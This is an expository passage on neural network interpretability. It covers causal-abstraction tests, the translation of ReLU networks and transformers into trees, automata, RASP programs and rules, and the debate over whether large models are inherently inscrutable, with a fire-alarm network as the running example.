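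One can also test whether two networks work in the same way without naming an algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* does this by making altered copies of each network, changing only parts that don't contribute to the task. It then checks how often a network's activations resemble those of its own copy more than those of the other network. The score is 0 if they always do, and close to 1 if they do only about half the time, since the networks are then indistinguishable.

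The paper's first test of this used transformers with known algorithms for deciding whether a list contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted duplicates. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. On sentences like the one about John and Mary, the average score was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

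If the score is reliable, researchers could study a Pythia model with 160 million weights and apply what they learn to one with 2.8 billion. But the method depends on knowing which parts don't contribute. In the paper, this information comes from earlier circuit studies, so some of the uncertainty about circuits also applies to the score. The method also assumes linear representations, because it measures similarity by how well a linear function can convert one network's activations into the other's.

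### What a successful match supports

If swaps along some direction match an algorithm on several kinds of new inputs, we can predict what changing that direction will do in this network on inputs like those tested. This helps us control the network, even if other algorithms match equally well. For example, the false carry variable still lets someone change 91 to 81.

The claim that the network itself uses the variable needs more evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that an observed effect may come from the intervention procedure. A researcher should therefore also check whether the same kind of map fails on a network with random weights, whether removing the direction harms normal performance, and whether the direction that carries the information is also the one that changes the output. In the mixed alarm, D passes the last two checks. If we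 fix D at 0, the alarm stays silent in all three cases where it should sound, and the direction that distinguishes D = 0 from D = 1 is also the one we change to control the alarm.

Geiger and colleagues adopt three criteria from philosophy for saying that a system's internal state represents a property: the state carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong. Because of the third criterion, an algorithm that matches a network slightly less well can be the better explanation of it. Suppose a trained alarm network treats one harmless combination of sensor readings as smoke. We could add this exception to the algorithm we use to describe the network and get an accuracy of 100%, but then the network could never be wrong about the variable, because we would have defined the variable by whatever the network does. If we keep the simpler algorithm,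 the accuracy is slightly lower, but we can say that the network misrepresents these readings as smoke and that this is why the alarm sounds.

All of these tests start with a proposed algorithm, and Méloux and colleagues point out that there is no systematic way to choose which algorithms to test. A person can easily write down a few candidates for adding numbers or comparing prices, but nobody has a candidate for most of what a language model does.

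## Translating a network into rules or programs

Researchers can translate a network into a decision tree, a set of rules or a program without starting from a candidate algorithm. If the result is short and accurate enough, people can read it in place of the network.

### A tree with exactly the same outputs

Once we know which of a network's ReLUs are on and which output zero, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so its output is a linear formula of the inputs. Each combination of on and off ReLUs therefore covers a region of the input space where one linear formula holds. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) uses this to build an equivalent decision tree, which splits the inputs according to one ReLU at a time.

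Suppose the alarm's two detectors and its test switch can each give any value from 0 to 1. In the MLP, one ReLU is on when smoke + heat is above 0, another when smoke + heat is above 1, and the last when D is greater than test. The tree is then:

- if smoke + heat is 0, D is 0 and the output is 0;
- if smoke + heat is above 0 but not above 1, D is smoke + heat, and the output is D − test if this is positive and 0 otherwise;
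- if smoke + heat is above 1, D is 1, and the output is 1 − test if this is positive and 0 otherwise.

The tree has five leaves, not eight, because some of the eight on-off combinations of the three ReLUs are impossible. For example, smoke + heat can't be above 1 without being above 0. For yes-or-no inputs, the tree agrees with the alarm's rule list in all eight cases. But it checks the sum of smoke and heat instead of each detector separately, and it distinguishes one active detector from two, which makes no difference to the alarm. Researchers call a tree oblique if it checks weighted sums of the inputs.

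*Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that ReLU networks with a single output have equivalent oblique trees, and *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves a similar result for all feedforward ReLU networks. These theorems don't cover ordinary transformers, because the softmax in their attention heads is not piecewise linear.

The tree can be enormous. Each additional neuron can double the number of regions, and Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, showed that M neurons are enough to represent an oblique tree with 2ᴹ leaves. For 100 neurons, that is about 10³⁰. Additional layers can multiply the regions even if there is only one input x between 0 and 1. The function

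t(x) = 2 · relu(x) − 4 · relu(x − 0.5)

rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so two neurons create two regions. If a second layer applies t to the result, the output rises and falls twice, which makes four regions. Ten such layers create 1,024 regions with 20 neurons, whereas a single layer of 20 neurons can create at most 21.

*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* describes finding and storing all the regions as a challenge. Following a single path doesn't help much, because with 100 neurons it can include 100 checks, each on a weighted sum of all the inputs. That takes about as much arithmetic as running the network. The alarm's original tree is readable because it is small and each check concerns one input, whereas an equivalent tree for a large network is large and its checks combine many inputs.

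### Trees and automata fitted to a network's answers

A shorter translation usually has to allow some errors. Its fidelity is how often it gives the same output as the network.

TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published in the 1990s, grows a small decision tree from a network's outputs. An ordinary tree-learning program has fewer examples to work with as the tree branches, so TREPAN generates new inputs that satisfy the conditions on the path so far and runs the network on them. It extends the tree at the leaf where this is likely to improve fidelity to the network most, and stops when the tree reaches a chosen size.

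In the kitchen from earlier, test mode stays off, and fire, a hot oven and burnt toast occur 10%, 10% and 20% of the time. Heat occurs without smoke in only 7.2% of cases, so a tree learned from 100 records might consist of the single rule "sound if there is smoke", which has a fidelity of 92.8%. TREPAN can generate many more inputs with heat but no smoke, and the network's outputs for them would show that the tree also needs a check for heat.

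Recurrent networks process a sequence one symbol at a time, so researchers have translated them into finite automata, which have a fixed number of states and move from one to another as they read each symbol. Barez and colleagues mention early work by Giles and others in 1992 and by Omlin and Giles in 1996. One method is to run the network on many sequences, group similar hidden states together, and record which group each symbol leads to. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) instead looked for sequences on which the automaton and the network disagreed, and used them to correct the automaton.

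For example, an alarm that smoke starts and only a reset button stops needs just two states, "silent" and "sounding". Suppose a recurrent network imitates it with one hidden value, which smoke sets to 0.97 and which then falls by 1% at each step. The network sounds the alarm while the value is above 0.5. After 50 steps the value is still 0.59, so the two-state automaton has perfect fidelity to the network on sequences of that length. But after 66 steps without new smoke, the network stops the alarm while the automaton keeps sounding it.

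Each position in a transformer can attend to all the earlier ones, so transformers don't carry a single state forward. RASP, the programming language that Tracr compiles into transformers, is a better target for translation because its operations correspond to attention heads and MLPs.

### Transformers designed to become programs

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, restricted training so that the finished transformer always corresponds to a program. Their model keeps each result as a separate variable instead of adding it to a shared residual stream, and each component learns which variables to read. Training gradually turns these choices from weighted mixtures into definite selections, after which people can convert the model directly into code.

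*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) extends this design to include continuous numbers, whereas the earlier programs typically used variables with a limited set of values. Each attention head copies one earlier value, and each small MLP usually combines two. To translate a head, the researchers check whether it always copies from the same distance back, or always the largest or smallest value within a certain range. To translate an MLP, they use a computer search to find a short formula that fits its inputs and outputs.

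One task was to say whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1. The extracted Python program contained awkward numbers such as 0.41 and 3.57, but simplifying it gave

y_t = x_t + x_{t−1} − 2 · x_t · x_{t−1},

which is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. The extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole numbers. MIPS, a method that extracts programs from recurrent networks, was perfect on 21. The worst result for Zhang and colleagues was 2% accuracy on a simulation of magnetism. These figures compare the programs with the right answers, so they don't show whether an error came from the network or from the translation.

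The design also limits what the network can do. Zhang and colleagues say tasks that combine information from many positions may need more layers as the sequence gets longer. The method also can't translate a transformer already trained in the ordinary way.

### Recovering programs from ordinary training

Compiled transformers are useful for testing a translation method because researchers already know the program each one implements. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* lists two such collections, one with 121 programs written by GPT-4 and another with 86 programs and their compiled transformers. Several researchers have recovered programs from such models. However, compiled transformers use all-or-nothing attention and often have more layers than they need, so a method that works on them might fail on a trained network. Some researchers have therefore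 converted compiled models so that their weights look more like those from ordinary training.

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) worked with transformers trained in the usual way. These were small versions of GPT-2 with one to four layers, each trained on a single task with inputs of up to about 50 tokens.

The method first rewrites the whole network as a program in a version of RASP. The translation is exact if a linear formula can replace layer normalisation, the step that rescales each vector. The program uses separate variables for information that reached a layer by different routes. It starts with two variables, one for the tokens and one for their positions. With four heads per layer, each layer adds four new versions of every variable, and splitting up the MLPs then doubles the total, so the number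 of variables grows tenfold per layer. A four-layer network ends up with 20,000 variables and 16,201,616 lines, most of which determine how pairs of variables affect attention.

The researchers then remove as many lines as possible and try to replace the remaining matrices with simple operations, such as "select the previous position". An input matches only if the program and the network make the same prediction at every position that counted in training. A decompilation succeeds if at least 90% of inputs match.

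A three-line program was enough for the four-layer network, whose task was to find the most frequent character in a string. The program calculates each character's share of the string, uses these shares as scores, and converts the scores into probabilities. The translation of a one-layer network for the same task started with 56 lines and produced an equivalent program.

Another network learned to copy lists that contain no repeated numbers. Its program labels each position with the number before it, finds the position whose label matches the current number, and outputs the number there. When it copies 14, 23, 6 and has just written 14, the position labeled 14 holds 23, so it writes 23 next. Researchers have found attention heads that work this way, called induction heads, in real language models.

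A third program checks brackets nested up to four deep. It calculates the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start token among the tokens so far. Since the start token occurs only once, its share represents one token. If the share of opening brackets exceeds that of closing brackets by three times the start token's share, three brackets are still open and the program allows one more.

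The method worked mainly for networks that could handle longer inputs than those they were trained on. On eight of 11 algorithmic tasks, at least one network still performed well on inputs of up to 150 tokens, and the researchers could decompile such a network for each of the eight. They could not decompile networks for parity, binary addition or copying with repeated symbols, on which no network generalised well. They also tested 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. Networks generalised on 14 of them, and decompilation worked for nine of those 14 and for none of the other three.

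The link between whether a network generalises and whether it can be decompiled isn't perfect. When the researchers trained ten networks on another copying task from different random starts, all ten generalised, but the researchers could decompile only seven. On a task with three interleaved sequences, they could decompile two of ten networks, although none generalised.

### Rules for attention heads in a language model

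Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, translated parts of GPT-2 small, a real language model. They used sparse autoencoders to find features in the input and output of each attention head, and then looked for rules that predict when an output feature is active. They describe three kinds of rule:

- A skip-gram rule activates a feature when one token appears anywhere before another, such as "If" before "then".
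- An absence rule suppresses a feature when a certain token is present.
- A counting rule depends on how often something appears. One feature, for example, tended to be more active when "games" appeared several times.

To find these rules, they calculated two scores from the head's weights. For an earlier feature k, a current feature q and an output feature u, these are

- attention score: d_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_k
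- value score: d_kᵀ W_Vᵀ u

where d_k and d_q are the features' directions and the W matrices belong to the head. The attention score measures how strongly q draws attention to k, and the value score measures how much k then activates u. If both are positive, the pair forms a skip-gram rule. If the attention score is high but the value score is negative, k draws attention away from other tokens and suppresses u.

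The skip-gram rules were tested on 100 features from each head. For each feature, the 100 passages that activated it most were collected, along with 100 random passages in which it was inactive, and half of these were used for the test. About 100 rules were enough to describe most features well, but features in later layers needed more rules, and the rules fitted them less well.

Skip-gram rules alone don't fully describe when a feature activates. For example, one feature usually activates when "://" appears before "com", as in a web address. If "twitter" also appears, it attracts attention and suppresses the feature. Friedman and colleagues found absence rules for more than a quarter of features even in the first layer. Their main test could easily miss such exceptions because it compared the strongest activations with random text, and few random passages contain both "://" and "com". So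 they also added suppressing words to suitable passages, which made the features less active.

### Matching outputs with a different computation

The rule "sound if there is smoke" would pass the 90% threshold in the kitchen, although it ignores the heat detector. If people start using the oven half of the time, the rule will be wrong in the 36% of cases where there is heat without smoke. Fidelity therefore depends on which inputs people test. A high score gives little reassurance about rare inputs or about a model used in a new setting.

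Even perfect fidelity on every normal input doesn't guarantee faithfulness, which requires a surrogate to describe the computation that the network actually performs. Zhang and colleagues provide an example with a task that simulates a spring. Their network usually learned to calculate each output from the previous two:

y_t = y_{t−1} − y_{t−2} + x_t

When they hid these two outputs from the network, it learned a different formula:

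y_t = −y_{t−3} + x_t + x_{t−1}

Applying the first formula twice gives the second, so both produce the same sequence. If the last three outputs were 0, 1 and 1 and the inputs are 0, both formulas give 0. But if we change the most recent output to 5, the first formula gives 4 and the second still gives 0. Someone who used the wrong formula as a surrogate would never notice the error on normal inputs, but would mispredict what happens after a sensor fault or a deliberate change to the stored values. Causal abstraction is a stricter test because it includes such interventions.

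Huang and colleagues ran into a related problem with six networks that were nearly perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens but failed on much longer ones. They could decompile three of the six when they required the program to match each network only up to 50 tokens. But those programs stopped matching the networks on longer inputs and so couldn't be used to explain why the networks failed there.

Huang and colleagues call a program "causally faithful" if it passes their 90% threshold, but the threshold measures only whether the program's predictions agree with the network's. A better reason to trust their programs is that they come from the network's weights rather than from a separate model fitted to its outputs. This isn't conclusive either, because pruning can produce misleading results, as it did in Drori's experiments.

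Researchers rarely use the same tests, so their results are hard to compare. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) reviewed 273 studies from 2017 to mid-2025 that combined deep learning with rules, logic or other symbolic methods, including 79 that extracted a symbolic description from a network. Evaluation methods varied widely, and few studies tested explanations on people. The review recommends reporting faithfulness as well as accuracy, and including user studies or tests designed for auditors when the stakes are high. It also lists measuring causal faithfulness in large models as an open problem. According to *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI* (Michel--Delétie and Sarker), researchers generally judge for themselves how interpretable their methods are.

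### The largest networks people have translated

The ordinary transformers that Huang and colleagues decompiled had at most four layers and about three million weights, not counting those that encode tokens and positions. GPT-2 small has 124 million weights, but the rules that describe it cover only parts of its computation.

| Type of network | Size | What the translation preserved |
|---|---|---|
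| Ordinary transformers trained on one task (Huang and colleagues) | Up to about 3 million weights | The same predictions on at least 90% of inputs, for 17 of 28 tasks |
| Transformers designed for translation (Zhang and colleagues) | Small models | Perfect answers on 20 of 24 tasks with whole numbers |
| GPT-2 small (Friedman and colleagues) | 124 million weights | When most of the tested attention features are active, but not the model's predictions |

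Even the partial translation of GPT-2 small is too long to read in full. The model has 144 attention heads, so 100 features per head and 100 rules per feature would make 1.44 million rules, not counting any for the MLPs. A person could check the rules for one feature, but the complete list would be as hard to understand as any other enormous rule-based model.

Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone could write a whole language model as a simple RASP program, because its training data are so varied. They find it plausible that language models contain short programs for particular tasks, and cite induction heads as a sign of this. They have not yet tested their method on a language model.

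## Whether the difficulty lies in the network or in the task

Nobody has yet translated a whole language model into rules that people can read. Either the network stores fairly simple methods in a tangled form, or predicting text takes so much knowledge that any model that does it well would be hard to read. Using a different kind of model could help a lot in the first case but not much in the second.

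In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, the blogger 1a3orn defends the view that the difficulty lies in the task. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, and others had suggested building AI from something more readable than deep learning models, because nobody can read the huge blocks of numbers in them. 1a3orn thinks that much more readable alternatives probably don't exist.

### Three premises about intelligence, matrices and text

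1a3orn's first premise is that general intelligence probably requires a massive number of simple, uniform, interconnected units. Evolution seems to have found no other way. Humans became intelligent by growing larger brains, even though large heads make childbirth dangerous, and flying animals that could not carry heavy skulls packed smaller neurons into their heads. Similarly, AI engineers spent decades on specialised systems for translation, speech and image recognition, and neural networks overtook those systems within a few years.

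The second premise is that systems that multiply matrices in synchronised steps are the easiest to inspect of the connected systems we know to be possible. Biological neurons fire at irregular times, which makes their activity harder to follow. If a network stored its weights in physical components instead of digital files, reading even one connection could take a lot of work.

The third premise is that the difficulty comes from what the model has to learn. Language can describe anything that exists or could exist, so a model trained on all human text has to represent an enormous range of things. 1a3orn predicts that any model with a transformer's perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, would be very hard to interpret at first. 1a3orn thinks this premise is probably true even if the other two are false.

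All three premises are empirical, and 1a3orn doesn't claim to have proved them. The evidence from evolution is fairly weak, because evolution works in small steps and never selected brains for being readable. It also never produced animals with wheels, though wheels are a good way to travel. The history of AI is better evidence, since many researchers wanted systems made of explicit rules and worked hard on them. Nobody still knows how to write rules that reliably count the palm trees in a 4K photograph, which consists of about 25 million numbers.

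The second premise compares matrices only with systems that are even harder to inspect, so it leaves open whether some matrix-based networks are much easier to read than others. 1a3orn accepts that people can improve on current ones. The third premise will remain a prediction until somebody tests it directly by building a different kind of model that predicts text equally well.

### A readable version that nobody can find

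Some commenters thought the argument undermined itself. Suppose researchers find that a group of neurons detects curves in images. They could replace those neurons with a short program that detects curves, and check that the network still behaves as before. If they could do this for every part, they would have a readable program for the whole network. The commenters asked why, if such a program is possible, people couldn't have written it in the first place.

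1a3orn replied that a readable form of a model can exist even if no one is able to find it. For example, every ReLU network has an equivalent decision tree, but a program that learns trees directly might not find that tree in any practical amount of time.

Even a short rule list can be hard to optimize. There are about 6 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose ten conditions out of 100 and put them in order, so a computer can't try every rule list of that length. It can eliminate many lists without trying them, but it usually can't improve a list by changing a rule very slightly. Gradient descent can improve a network with small changes because it calculates, for every weight at once, whether a small increase would reduce the error.

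The commenters answered that learning decision trees is an unusually crude method. People wrote readable chess programs by hand that evaluated positions reasonably well until neural networks replaced them. One commenter also argued that the search must be feasible, because if gradient descent finds an algorithm during training, finding it can't take more computation than the training did.

That limit applies only to finding the algorithm as the network stores it. Making it readable may take much more work. Huang and colleagues got their three-line program only by training a network, then cutting down an enormous translation of it. Gradient descent can also miss a short program that people already know, as it did with binary addition. The direct approach works where people understand the task, but nobody understands language well enough to write down how to produce it.

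### Difficulty that the network adds

Another commenter agreed that very readable alternatives were unlikely but objected to attributing all the difficulty to the subject matter. Superposition and tangled representations make networks harder to interpret, and they aren't properties of language. For instance, the fire alarm's mixed network is harder to read than the original, although both perform the same task.

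A useful way to settle the disagreement is to separate how much any good model of a task must contain from how much harder a particular model makes that content to find. Comparing weight-sparse transformers with dense ones measures the second. The sparse models' circuits were much smaller than those of equally good dense models, so much of the dense circuits' size did not come from the tasks. This doesn't refute the third premise, because sparse models are also matrices and even their small circuits took a lot of work to understand.

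In *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, Byrnes (2025) asked whether the source code of a readable AI would contain facts like "tires are usually black". If it did, the code would be so long as to be basically inscrutable, since there are many types of tire and even black ones don't look black when muddy. If it didn't, the code would have to define a learning algorithm that discovers such facts. That algorithm could be simple and readable, but so was the one that produced GPT-3's 175 billion weights.

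Replacing the weights with the arrows of a causal diagram wouldn't help by itself. If the diagram had 175 billion arrows between unnamed variables, people would face the problem Wentworth described for small diagrams, on a much larger scale. Making the model small enough to read isn't realistic either. An adult knows roughly 20,000 words, so a model with 175,000 numbers would have fewer than nine for each word, and those would have to include all the information about the thing the word refers to.

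There is also a mathematical reason to expect large models. Shane Legg proved in 2006 that a predictor able to learn every computable sequence up to a certain complexity must be about that complex itself. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that implements it. The theorem covers predictors that can learn all such sequences, so it doesn't establish how complex a model of English text has to be. It also doesn't show that a long program must be hard to read.

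One commenter imagined a chatbot that skilled programmers had written by hand, with a chess engine for chess, an algebra package for equations, a rhyme checker for poems and a long list of facts. Changing the entry "penguins live in Antarctica" to "penguins live in Canada" would make penguins appear in its poems about Canada and disappear from those about Antarctica. The program would be too long for anyone to read in full, but anyone could find the part that matters for one question. In a transformer, people have to search for that part and then test whether they have found it. If such a program is possible, the third premise is true of the total amount to read but false of the difficulty of reading any one part. Nobody has come close to writing one. Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge as logical rules, began in 1984 and never produced anything comparable to a language model.

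### Fixed modules and narrow links

A commenter who had studied brains thought that they were easier to understand as systems than transformers, although both are large networks of simple units. The substantia nigra, a small region deep in the brain, does much the same job in the same place across people and even species. Long-range connections between regions form before birth, and afterwards neurons can change their connections only over short distances. The commenter therefore proposed AI systems made of large matrices, with fixed connections between them and deliberate limits on the information they carry.

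1a3orn supported the idea but expected it to have limits, because the more intelligent animals seem to have more brain tissue without a fixed function. The commenter replied that the human cortex is less flexible than people think. If a child lost half of the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, and gained the same amount of visual cortex, the brain would not rewire itself to restore the usual proportions, and the child would see very well but plan badly. This was a thought experiment, and neither side offered measurements of how much modularity a capable system can have.

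Fixed positions would make labels more useful. If every trained copy of a network represented smoke in the same place, researchers would only have to find that place once. At present, retraining a network can move a function somewhere else or spread it over several layers. But fixed connections don't determine what information passes through them, as the modular alarm with the hidden test signal showed. Designers would also have to limit how much information each connection can carry, which can reduce performance.

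A more modest proposal is to separate only the parts that most need to be readable. Some systems that learn by trial and error have one component that predicts what will happen and another that evaluates how good the outcome would be. Even if nobody can read either component, people know where to look for the system's goals. An ordinary language model has no such built-in division, and its knowledge and its ways of making decisions are mixed together in the same weights. But the evaluating component has to refer to things in the world, such as people or smoke, and it can do this only through the variables that the predicting component has learned. Somebody still has to find out what those variables stand for.

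### Restricting how people build the system

A reply to Byrnes argued from engineering practice that people who need a complex product to be secure usually restrict the methods for building it, instead of using any method that works and trying to secure the product afterwards. Proving that software is secure can be fairly easy if programmers write it in a suitable language and style, but proving even simple things about a machine-code program downloaded from the internet can be extremely hard.

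It can be hard to tell whether a program will ever stop. A program that repeats a step exactly 100 times will stop, provided the step itself does. But another program might take a positive whole number, halve it if it is even, triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat this until it reaches 1. Starting from 6, it goes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2 before reaching 1. Mathematicians believe that it stops for every positive whole number (the Collatz conjecture), but nobody has been able to prove it. A programmer can avoid this kind of problem by using only loops with a fixed number of repetitions.

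Others in the discussion pointed out that the example was less hopeless than it sounded. Mathematicians have proved weaker results about the Collatz process, and computers have checked every starting number up to 2⁷¹, so a program that only accepts starting numbers of up to 64 bits is known to stop. Restricting the inputs can be enough to show that a program stops, even when the general problem is unsolved.

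The same approach can give guarantees about models that nobody reads. If the fire alarm's manufacturer trains a perceptron but never lets the weights for smoke and heat go below zero, adding smoke can never silence the alarm, whatever else training does to the weights. The manufacturer could extend the rule to networks with hidden layers by forbidding negative weights on every path from the smoke and heat inputs to the output. This would exclude the alarm's MLP, which computes D by subtracting one neuron from another, but allow the perceptron, which computes the same function.

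The restriction is much harder to specify for a language model. "More smoke must never silence the alarm" is easy to write down, but nobody has an equally exact definition of what it means for a model not to deceive people. One could instead require the training method to store every concept in a known format, so that people would at least know how to look one up, even among a billion. Transformers designed to be converted into programs are a step in this direction, but they are small and solve narrow tasks.

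The engineering argument is a good reason to choose a restriction before training, and the alarm shows that some restrictions don't reduce performance. But the alarm doesn't show that any restricted method can match an ordinary transformer on text. 1a3orn's argument is about whether one can, so the two positions are compatible. Somebody who accepts both might conclude that people should use less capable systems where they need guarantees.

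### Tables with meaningful columns

For many everyday predictions, an accurate model may not need to be opaque. Rudin, who opposed using post-hoc explanations in courts and hospitals, also denied that people generally have to trade accuracy for readability. Her claim is mainly about tables with meaningful columns, such as age or blood pressure. She argued that when such data is carefully prepared, complicated models often do no better than short rule lists or logistic regression. A readable model can also help analysts find and correct mistakes in the data, which improves the next version.

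One of her examples is a rule list for predicting whether somebody will be arrested again within two years:

- if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest;
- else if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest;
- else if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest;
- else predict no arrest.

This list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts have used, on data from Broward County, Florida. This counts against COMPAS but is weaker evidence about neural networks. COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, and it may not be a complicated model.

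Many different models can be almost equally accurate on the same data, which Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. Rudin's more general argument is that if there are very many such models, at least one of them is likely to be readable.

With three yes-or-no inputs, there are 256 functions. Only one matches the fire alarm in all eight cases, but eight others match it in seven. One of these is "sound if there is smoke and test mode is off", and another is "sound if test mode is off". Someone who accepts one mistake can therefore replace three rules and a default with a single condition.

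The single condition is wrong only when there is no smoke, no heat and no test, but a kitchen is usually in that state, so the alarm would sound nearly all the time. Which models count as equally good depends on how often each case occurs and how much each mistake matters. A mistake that kills somebody may hardly affect the average accuracy if the case is rare.

The Rashomon argument is strongest when the outcome is hard to predict. If the best possible model is right 70% of the time and is tested on 1,000 people, chance alone can easily move its measured accuracy by two or three percentage points. Many models, including simple ones, will fall within that range. This doesn't guarantee that one of them is readable, and finding the best small tree or rule list can take a lot of computation. But anyone can check whether a readable model does as well on a particular table by fitting one and comparing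 it with the others.

Opaque models for tables have improved since Rudin wrote. Hollmann and others reported in 2025 that TabPFN, a transformer designed for tables of up to 10,000 rows, did better at classification in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest competing methods did after four hours of tuning. Those methods included large collections of decision trees, which are also hard to read. The result is an average over many datasets, so it doesn't test Rudin's claim about any one of them. But anyone who wants to show that a rule list is as accurate as an opaque model now has to compare it with a stronger model than in 2018.

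### Text and images

The gap is much larger for text. An n-gram model predicts the next word from the few words before it, using counts of how often each word followed them in the training text. Anyone can check a prediction by looking up the counts. On the One Billion Word Benchmark, a standard test in the 2010s, an n-gram model that used the four preceding words reached a perplexity of 67.6 in 2013, meaning its predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 68 equally likely words. Transformer-XL, a transformer from 2019, reached 21.8. Current language models are far more capable than Transformer-XL.

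The n-gram model contained more than a billion word sequences, so it was also far too large to read as a whole, even though it was a much worse model of text. This fits 1a3orn's third premise. But the comparison also supports the objection about tangled representations, because each count in the table has an obvious meaning, while an individual weight in a transformer usually doesn't.

Longer contexts don't remove the problem. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are more than 10²³ possible sequences of five words, so most sensible long sentences have never occurred. A model that only counts word sequences has no way to match two new sentences that mean the same thing, whereas neural language models learn to do this from the same kind of text.

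For images, models that predict from named concepts come closer to the accuracy of ordinary networks. Koh and others tested concept bottleneck models in 2020 on photographs of 200 bird species. An ordinary network identified 82.7% of the birds correctly. A concept bottleneck model reached 80.1% when they trained its two parts together and 76.0% when they trained them separately. Separate training follows the design more faithfully, because the second part learns from the true concept values and can't learn to use leaked information. Requiring the prediction to go through the named concepts therefore lowered accuracy by about seven percentage points rather than three. Both versions also used an ordinary network to recognise the concepts, so people could interpret only the last step.

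People can make a neural network for text more readable but less efficient, for example by limiting the number of weights or active neurons, but the result is still a neural network. No rule list, decision tree or hand-written causal model is currently an alternative to a transformer for open-ended conversation, translation or writing code.

A bank that decides on loans from a table of incomes and debts, or a hospital that estimates a risk from a dozen measurements, can fit both kinds of model and see how much accuracy, if any, it would lose by using the readable one. Where people already understand a task completely, as with addition or the fire alarm, they can write the rules without training anything. Many other systems combine perception with a decision. A camera-based fire alarm needs a network to recognise smoke, but its manufacturer can still write the rule that test mode silences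 the alarm, and inspectors can check that rule without understanding the network. They would have to test separately how reliably the network recognises smoke.
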